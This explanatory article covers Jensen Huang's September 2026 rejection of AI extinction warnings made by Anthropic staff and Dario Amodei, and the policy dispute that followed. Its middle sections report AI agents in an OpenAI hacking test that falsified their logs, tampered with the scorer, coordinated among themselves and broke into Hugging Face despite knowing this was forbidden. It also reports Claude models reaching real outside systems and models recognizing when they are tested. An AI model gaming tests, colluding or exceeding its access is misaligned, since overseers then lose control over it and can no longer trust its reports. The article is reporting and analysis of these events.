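# Jensen Huang's September 2026 dismissal of Anthropic's AI catastrophe warnings

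## What had people at Anthropic warned of by September 2026?

In a CBS television interview in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a 0% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) would end the world by 2030. He called warnings of AI catastrophe irresponsible and suggested that the people who make them have ulterior motives. Days earlier, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned in alarm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. Huang and Amodei had publicly disagreed since 2025 about the risks of AI, its effect on jobs and the sale of advanced chips to China.

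Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since. The company, based in Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units, chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first sold them for video games. Training a large AI model uses much the same arithmetic, and demand from AI developers has made Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Amodei began his career in biology and moved into AI in 2014. He worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic develops the Claude models and has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading AI firms, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as the current winner of the AI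 race, with two profitable quarters in a row. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

A few terms recur in the dispute. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not necessarily extinction. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at essentially every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement means that AI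 systems do a growing share of the work of building better successors. Safety researchers worry that each generation of models could speed up the development of the next while alignment work falls behind.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday, September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilization, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they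 trusted nobody else to reach superintelligence responsibly.

Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," a sentence that spread much more widely than the rest. It describes what he says other people believe is possible, and it gives no probability. He added that this was no marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the passage at length.

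The resignation post had drawn more than 115 million views by the following day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told the outlet that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating its valuation. That is fairly good evidence that Coxon had no financial motive. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how a public call to rein in both companies would make those worth more.

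Axios reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that future pressure would lead it to do so: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that colleagues sometimes justified pushing ahead with an excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Gonzales (2026) reports that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers and said that current AI does not yet threaten civilization. He said colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity."

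Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognize when someone is testing them and reason about it. This makes it harder to check any of this from the outside, because a model's good behavior in a test it recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. He proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI begin by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, perhaps followed by international agreements.

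### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." He also said that the risk from current models is low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) included this qualification, but many shorter accounts left it out.

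Hubinger's 10% covers the decade to September 2036, and he did not say how much of that risk falls before the end of 2030. An even spread over the ten years would put about 4% in that period, but it is probably wrong for someone who thinks the danger begins with systems that do not exist yet. The actual share depends on how soon he expects those systems.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a longer statement, noting that he was not writing on behalf of his employer. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that this "could happen in the next few years." He added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies continue anyway because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

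Marks was also more specific than Coxon about the technical difficulty. Engineers cannot program an AI model's behavior the way they program ordinary software. They have methods that nudge a model toward better behavior, but none that aligns it robustly. Insofar as a plan exists, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. This plan would have AI systems help build their successors, which is the process that worries Hubinger. Marks said many staff desperately want to slow down. He had signed an open letter to that effect in July, which Nolan reported had more than 1,300 signatories across the frontier companies.

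Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has likewise spoken of a "non-zero chance" that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)," or probability of doom. These estimates are personal judgments, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and those of two well-informed people can differ by a factor of ten. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how the once esoteric habit of estimating p(doom) had become a matter for lawmakers and investors within a day of Coxon's post.

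### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation. The essay, quite different in tone, began with the benefits he expects, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He then argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, which he called pacing. Training and technical progress would continue, but safety work would have time to keep up, and outside evaluators would have time to confirm that it had.

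One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He saw this across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, if unchecked, could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems," and he thought companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all."

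His other reason was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task of many steps on its own, using software tools.) The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

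OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to obtain a secret string, the "flag." On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work in isolation. Some had accidentally received impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, one of these agents found that it could leave messages for others in a software repository they all used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board. By July 13 about 1,200 had joined, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

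The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce a correct answer to any task. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read their logs and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to swap the target programs for easier ones, tamper with the scorer and falsify their own logs. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the group information, sometimes after a lot of pressure from agents that had taken on the role of recruiter.

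The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for clues about the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it made a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's server to return unrelated data, and by that afternoon another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' written reasoning shows they recognized the activity as out of bounds and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. Activity declined on July 12, when many of the runs ended and the stolen access had revealed little about the scorer.

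The investigators agreed on the investigation's scope with OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They took no payment and, apart from the redactions they flagged, reported none that mattered to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, or examine the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), attributed most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wanted to fool the scorer and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

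Amodei described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The investigators' account supports the claim of sacrifice, but it also records duplicated work and coordination that sometimes broke down into conflict. The swarm's goal was only to pass a test. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he was concerned about what a more skilled swarm could do if it misbehaved in the same way. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to grow from there.

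This inference holds only if capabilities grow as fast as Amodei expects and the misalignment persists as they grow. The investigation is evidence only about misalignment in the models of July 2026. The companies' executives have given some reason to doubt that it will persist. Nolan reported that they say more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, but concede that the consequences are worse when such a model does go astray. A swarm of thousands of agents also gives rare failures many chances to occur. Amodei worried that the botnet "could" become possible, but did not predict that it would happen.

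He also rejected the idea that this was one company's failure, and Anthropic had incidents of its own. Gonzales recounted four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests that were mistakenly connected to the open internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no sign that its agents had tried to coordinate, and in later trials Mythos 5 mostly stopped when told unambiguously that its actions were affecting the real internet. That is a milder failure than OpenAI's. Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to mistake the real systems for part of the simulation, but later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

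Calls to pause AI date back to 2023, but Amodei thought they made little sense then. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he thought studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models have failures worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

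### The three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who get ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to taking this step immediately and on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would be free to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with them.

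Embedded evaluators make it possible to verify that a company is slowing down if it has promised to, but they do not slow anything down by themselves. The limits come in the next step, which Amodei called democratic coordination, where frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Anthropic did not undertake this step alone. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, since a joint slowdown could fall under antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

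In the remaining step, global coordination, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Nolan said they might start, for example, with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei did not insist on a strict order for the steps, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) credited Anthropic with being the first AI company to commit to such measures without waiting for others, but judged the measures modest. That seems right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asked why anyone should let the industry, and the company at the front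 of it, police itself.

### How Amodei's position had moved

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that was in some ways bleaker than the one in September. In extracts printed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he expected AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years and saw a serious risk of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more." Yet he did not want to slow AI development. In Puel's summary, Amodei then believed that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

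By June Amodei wanted binding rules. In an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He foresaw a time, "perhaps relatively soon," when AI might resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes and would call for harsher measures, but he thought policymakers should not adopt them prematurely. Three months later he had decided that testing was not enough and that the pace of AI development had to change.

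In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He also still wanted the United States to maintain export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries, especially China.

### Did anyone forecast extinction by 2030?

News reports tended to merge these statements. An Axios story that quoted Coxon and Hubinger opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade," although Coxon had by then resigned and Hubinger had spoken of the next ten years. A few days later, Amodei's essay gave a time frame of 6 to 12 months for a quite different kind of harm.

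| Who | In what capacity | Harm | Time frame | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Departing employee, describing what AI's builders believe | Death of all humans | By the end of the decade | None stated |
| Hubinger | Head of alignment science, giving a personal estimate | Death of all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Marks | Head of a safety team, writing personally | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Could come in the next few years | None stated |
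| Amodei | Chief executive, in a published essay | Takeover of the internet, with hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | 6 to 12 months | None stated |

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei appears ever to have forecast that humanity will die out by 2030. Amodei's most specific warning concerned a catastrophic risk. He also wrote in June that misbehavior by autonomous AI could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity itself, but he gave no date for that. In November he objected to the idea of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small, though not exactly zero.

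Even Coxon and Marks, who came closest to naming 2030, said "could." A person can consistently believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that it very probably will not. It is harder to tell whether Amodei's published position matches what he and his senior colleagues think in private. Coxon said that executives tone down their fears for the press, and Marks's remark about senior employees suggests the same. Outsiders cannot check either claim, but both men had worked at Anthropic, and Marks still did.

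## What did Huang say in the CBS interview?

Huang spoke to Jo Ling Kent, senior business and technology correspondent at CBS News, for *CBS Sunday Morning*. CBS broadcast the interview on September 20, 2026, according to Hussein's New York Post article that day, *There's a '0% chance' AI will end the world by 2030* (2026). The broadcast came eight days after Amodei's essay and twelve days after Coxon's resignation.

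CBS released parts of the interview before airing it in full. The first article, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed…*, appeared on Friday, September 18, and the network also previewed the interview on its evening news. Bloomberg reported the 0% figure the same Friday. Some commentary therefore appeared before anyone outside CBS could watch the whole interview.

The day after the broadcast, Fortune published *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026), which quotes Huang's answers at length but omits Kent's questions, so it is uncertain exactly what prompted each answer. Judging by the answers, Kent asked whether AI could end the world by 2030, why people in the industry warn of this, how fast companies should move, and whether AI needs new laws.

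### The 0% chance

Huang told Kent that 2030 "is not going to be the end of the world" and put the odds at 0%. He was probably responding to Coxon's line about the end of the decade.

Taken literally, Huang's claim covers only one outcome, the end of the world, over about four years. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years could also be right if all of that risk came after 2030. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents seizing the internet does not conflict with Huang's claim, because even that would not end the world. Someone could accept Huang's figure and still think that AI companies should slow down.

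Huang does not seem to hold such a middle position. In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI as the end of humanity was "complete nonsense," without limiting that claim to any date. He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy because he thought an overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. The year 2030 in the CBS interview probably came from the question or from that month's news, and it is unlikely to mean that Huang expects the danger to begin after that.

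The closest Huang comes to giving a reason in his quoted remarks is saying that the warnings are not grounded in science. That is a fair criticism of exact probabilities of doom, since estimates like Hubinger's are personal judgments. But if nobody has a scientific basis for estimating the risk, Huang has no scientific basis for ruling it out.

Dina (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Earlier, at the All-In Summit, Huang had called apocalyptic predictions unscientific, which Dina described as a claim about evidence rather than probability. Dina also noted that the AI labs themselves do not use the number zero. They publish safety frameworks, capability thresholds and risk estimates, which are tools for operating under uncertainty.

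Huang could have made better arguments for a very low figure, such as that today's agents are far too weak to threaten everyone or that four years is too short for that to change, but the quoted remarks contain no argument of this kind. People also say "zero percent" when they mean "not worth worrying about," and on television he may have meant no more than that. Even this weaker claim depends on evidence about AI progress and safety, which he did not discuss in the quoted remarks.

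### Irresponsible warnings and ulterior reasons

Huang also objected to how the warnings address the public. "Scaring people is unnecessary," he told Kent, and he called it irresponsible. Hussein placed "irresponsible" directly after that remark, while Hong placed it after a remark about motives. In both versions, Huang was criticizing the speakers' conduct. He accepted that the underlying worries about safety are legitimate.

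The charge of irresponsibility depends heavily on the risk being 0%. If there is no risk, frightening people only does harm. If the risk is even a few percent, it would be more irresponsible for the people who build AI to keep quiet than to warn people. Coxon had accused executives of something close to that when he wrote that they soften their language for the press.

Huang then said that claims about the end of the world made no sense to him coming from the people making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons." He added that he did not know what their motives were. Prokerala's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, listed the possible motives he raised as political, commercial or attention-seeking.

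"Must" is too strong here. Huang seems to have reasoned that the warnings are baseless, that people who build AI know enough to see this, and that they therefore have some other purpose. He leaves out the possibility that they sincerely believe the warnings and are wrong. Hubinger had insisted that he and his colleagues were sincere, and Coxon had no evident financial motive. A sincere belief can also be good for business, and Huang is open to the same suspicion because his company sells chips to the firms that would be slowing down. But an interest in a conclusion is not evidence that someone is lying about it, and Huang offers no other evidence in his quoted remarks.

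Huang admitted that he did not know their motives, so this is a suspicion rather than an accusation. It is also hard for Anthropic to answer, because it includes no specific charge to rebut, such as that the company exaggerates risks to raise its valuation before going public.

### Safety as an engineering problem

According to Hong, Huang wanted companies to devote engineering resources to safety and verification, and he treated safety as mainly a matter for engineers rather than regulators. "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen," Huang said, adding that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

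Huang and Amodei agree that companies should not go faster than they should, and Amodei wrote a long essay about how to tell when they are going too fast. They disagree about who decides and by what test. Huang's test was whether a product is ready. According to Prokerala, he said that firms should not release systems that are unready or unsafe, and that the industry should support American prosperity without compromising the safety of its products.

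A test at release would miss much of what worried Amodei. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing and mostly involved an unreleased model. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside companies, before there is any product to certify. A company could follow Huang's rule and still have both problems, unless he meant readiness to cover internal use as well, which the quoted remarks don't make clear.

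The engineering view also assumes that engineers have working methods, or will have them in time. Marks had said that they have no robust method yet. If he is right, more money and staff for safety would help, but companies could still reach dangerous capabilities before the engineering is finished. This is Amodei's argument for pacing. Huang might reply that engineers usually solve such problems as they go, but he would need to explain why that should hold for systems that can recognize when someone is testing them.

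According to Dina, Huang also said that the industry should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anyone else." Dina saw this as a reversal because Huang had said at the All-In Summit that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. (Dina's headline dated that remark to August, but the summit took place in mid-September, days before the interview.) The two positions differ mostly in emphasis, since on both occasions Huang left each company to judge its own work and allowed that a company might have to hold back.

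Huang does differ from Amodei, though, in saying "irrespective of anyone else." Amodei wants companies to agree on limits so that none falls behind by slowing down alone. In Huang's view, each company monitors its own safety and sets its own pace, so there is nothing to coordinate. That would work if competitive pressure never led a company to misjudge its own readiness, but Coxon expected that it would.

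### The laws that already exist

Huang also said that lawmakers should hold AI companies accountable under current laws and regulations before rushing to write new ones. "Go and read between the lines," he told Kent, claiming that the companies calling for caution are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than asking for more. He urged people not to let the "doomsday narrative" bring that about.

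This is the most specific ulterior motive in the quoted remarks, and it fits poorly with his statement that he did not know the motives. By telling people to read between the lines, Huang also acknowledged that the companies had not openly asked for this. In the passages Hong quoted, he did not name the laws he had in mind. Antitrust law seems most likely, since Amodei had written that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. But Huang's claim is at best incomplete, because Amodei had also called on governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, which would be a new legal duty.

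### Whom did he mean?

In the remarks that news outlets quoted, Huang named neither Anthropic nor Amodei. He spoke of "they," "them" and "the people who are doing it." CBS was similarly vague in its early coverage, referring to "worried industry leaders" in both its Friday article and the page for its evening news clip, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go…*.

Other outlets added the names of specific AI leaders or companies. Hong opened by presenting Huang as answering AI leaders "like Sam Altman and Dario Amodei." Prokerala mentioned the same two men as background. Revell (2026) did not name the source of the fears in the headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, but Fox Business gave the web page a title in which Huang dismisses extinction warnings "from OpenAI, Anthropic."

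Huang very probably had Anthropic in mind, and probably OpenAI too, although this is an inference. His remark about escaping existing laws makes sense only if it refers to companies, so it cannot be about Coxon, who had left the industry and had no laws to escape. Amodei's essay had set off the argument about slowing down, Altman had responded favorably to it, and Huang had been disagreeing with Amodei in public for more than a year.

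Huang was rejecting the idea that the world will end by 2030. When a report names the companies as his target, readers can easily conclude that the companies predicted this. Neither Anthropic nor Amodei appears to have done so.

In the quoted remarks, Huang also doesn't address most of Amodei's proposals, including embedded evaluators, common safety standards and agreements with other governments. He doesn't mention the Hugging Face incident either. News reports use only a small part of a long interview, so he may have discussed some of this with Kent. He had no obvious reason to reject all of the proposals, since he said companies should put more resources into verification, and giving outside evaluators access to their work is one way to do that.

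### How the press framed it

CBS changed its emphasis over the weekend. Its Friday article led with speed, and the headline quoted Huang's "as fast as we can" but left out the limit that follows it in the sentence Hong quoted. CBS News' later article, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, led with his rejection of catastrophe warnings. Its summary said Huang considers predictions that AI will destroy humanity "in a few years" irresponsible and unscientific, which is a fair account of what he told Kent.

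| Outlet | What it put first | Whom it presented as the target |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 18 | Developing AI as fast as possible | "Worried industry leaders" |
| CBS News, later article | Rejection of "doomsday narratives" | Nobody, in the headline or summary |
| Fortune (Hong), September 21 | "Ulterior reasons" | "AI leaders," with Altman and Amodei named in the opening |
| Fox Business (Revell), September 21 | The world will not end in 2030 | OpenAI and Anthropic, in the web page's title |

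Fortune's version was the most personal. Its headline had Huang calling AI leaders "irresponsible," though in the quotation he applied the word to what they were doing. The headline also included the ulterior reasons but left out his admission that he did not know what they were. But Hong gave readers more context for judging Huang, noting that Nvidia's chips power much of the AI industry and that the company's market value has risen with demand for AI. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

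Fox Business focused on reassurance and regulation. Revell's headline quoted the line about 2030, and according to the summary, Huang urged using existing laws over new AI rules. Coverage elsewhere tended to give this policy position less attention than the 0% figure.

Some headlines overstated what Huang said. The Japanese business site Toyo Keizai Online carried a Bloomberg report, *フアンCEOは不安を否定* (2026), under a full headline saying that Huang "completely" denied the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. He told Axios something close to that in July, but in the lines quoted from the CBS interview he gave a figure only for 2030.

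The interview aired in a week when the White House was making similar arguments. Hong compared Huang's remarks with President Donald Trump's view that existing criminal and civil law can deal with concerns about AI. On September 19, the day before the broadcast, Trump said he would create an "AI Force," modeled on the Space Force, and appoint an AI "czar," and promised not to stifle the technology's growth. In the title of one clip, CBS described Huang as agreeing with Trump on AI. They did agree about new regulation, but according to Dina, Huang had declined to adopt Trump's description of AI fears as a hoax.

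## What else did Huang argue that month?

Huang had been making parts of the same case for weeks before CBS broadcast the interview. At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina on September 2, six days before Coxon resigned, he argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than "hypothetical, theoretical harm." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. Laws on seat belts and crash standards also helped make cars safer. Amodei's essay came out ten days after the meeting, so Huang's objection to regulating speculative risks was not a reaction to it.

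### Cyber fears as sales talk

On September 10, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry "is getting ready to launch some products." He added, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Bomey (2026) presented this as a dismissal of recent AI fears in general, but the quoted words are only about cyber threats. They also came two days after a resignation over a different issue.

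It is also unclear how cynically he meant them. In the same talk he called cybersecurity the likely next major use of AI, since automated programming speeds up both finding security flaws and fixing them. 권 (2026), in *젠슨 황 엔비디아 CEO "사이버보안, AI 다음 대형 시장"*, took the remark about creating a problem to mean that AI produces new threats and therefore new demand for AI to stop them. Huang added that some ways of doing this are responsible and others less desirable. On 권's reading, he was mostly describing a business opportunity, one Nvidia shares in through partnerships with CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palantir. Nine days earlier he had appeared at CrowdStrike's conference with the company's chief executive, George Kurtz. *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reported that speakers there discussed new cyber risks from AI agents and the need for defenders to adopt the same technology quickly.

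If Huang did mean that the industry is inventing the threat, the evidence is against him. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, Hugging Face. Huang knew the company well, because Nvidia had announced earlier in September that it would buy it for about $13 billion.

One break-in cannot show how large the threat is. The agents used working credentials they found exposed online, and another target might have been harder to break into.

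Security firms profit from fear, and some probably exaggerate, which is a reason to rely on investigators with nothing to sell. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment for their investigation, described a real attack.

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he spent more time explaining specifically why people should be less afraid.

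### A call from the president

On Monday, September 14, President Trump phoned Huang during an onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He added that opposition to AI helps people who do not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*.

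Accounts differ on how fully Huang agreed with Trump. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reported that Huang agreed with the president and said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, also reported that the two men dismissed fears of an AI takeover together, but found Huang more nuanced after the call. Huang praised Coxon for "great courage" and said that people should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously, which suggests he did not think the whole thing was a hoax.

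The praise is also hard to reconcile with what CBS broadcast six days later. If Coxon was courageous, he presumably meant what he wrote, and he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone. Coxon, who had worked alongside these people, also said that executives are more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of exaggerating for gain. That makes it harder for Huang to argue that Coxon was sincere but his former bosses were not.

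Huang also said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. Investors had taken the calls for a slowdown seriously, and technology stocks fell that day on concern that AI spending would slow. Nvidia's shares lost 3.4%.

### Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce

The next day Amodei and Huang made opposing arguments in the same keynote at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed Amodei and then Huang.

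Amodei also used a car analogy, asking the audience to imagine that a rival carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes, while their own company believes it has the best safety record. 金融界's *AI巨头吵翻了！黄仁勋：AI不需要新法律* (2026) reports him as saying that such a company must examine itself before blaming the rival, because no company is perfect. He wanted the leading AI developers to follow common safety standards instead of each deciding for itself.

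He also tried to show that slowing down would mean giving up less than people fear. He said businesses and society had so far found only 5% to 10% of the potential value of AI at its present level. The figure can only be a rough guess, but the point is reasonable for companies that are still learning to use the models they have. It is less convincing for the cures Amodei hopes for, since those presumably depend on much better models.

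Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can," a line that made headlines without its qualification. According to 金融界, he went on to say that a company that loses control, or thinks its product is unsafe, can stop and get it right. 凤凰网's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026) similarly reported him saying that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's function, performance or safety. Huang also said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

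Amodei and Huang both thought a company should hold back when it has doubts about safety. Amodei wanted an agreed standard for this, whereas Huang trusted the company and its customers. In *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, 鲍 reported Huang's view that market forces already achieve what others want from regulation.

Market forces give companies a strong reason not to sell products that hurt their buyers, but they work less well when the harm falls on somebody else. In July, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so customers could not have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy it. The threat of lawsuits might discourage such harm, but that threat comes from the law rather than the market.

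Benioff later took a position between his two guests. He said the labs can set their own pace and must answer for what they do.

### Does "don't release it" cover harm before release?

Huang's advice at Dreamforce did not cover what happens inside a company before it has a product. He addressed this eight days later in an interview with Ezra Klein, which The New York Times published as a podcast on September 23. Dina (2026) reported in *Don't ship the product* that much of the conversation was about the Hugging Face incident.

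Huang told Klein that the incident had revealed two engineering problems. The first was containment, which requires testers to isolate agents properly in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The second was alignment, by which he meant ruling out certain methods that software might use to achieve its goal. If the labs claim that containment is impossible, he said, "we have to shut the labs down."

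His rule therefore covers testing, at least in principle, and its penalty is harsher than anything Amodei proposed. But it probably would not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation and had no reason to announce that it could not contain them. A company usually discovers that its sandbox is flawed when something escapes. To catch the problem earlier, someone, preferably from outside the company, has to test the sandbox before the experiment starts. Huang supports part of this, since he told Klein that he favors third-party safety auditors.

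Containment may also become harder as models improve, because models that get better at hacking will also get better at defeating a sandbox's defenses. Engineers can strengthen sandboxes too, so containment won't necessarily fail, but a sandbox that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for the next one.

Huang's description of alignment seems too simple. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July knew their actions were out of bounds and took them anyway, so a clearer list of forbidden methods would not have solved the problem. The hard part is getting a model to respect limits it already understands, and Marks said no robust method exists for doing that.

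Huang offered chip design as a model, saying that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. The comparison is useful, and a lab that followed it would be doing much of what Amodei wants. But verifying a chip differs from evaluating an AI model, because engineers check a chip against a detailed specification and the chip does not behave better because someone is testing it. Coxon said that AI models now routinely recognize tests, so even a tenfold increase in testing could give misleading results.

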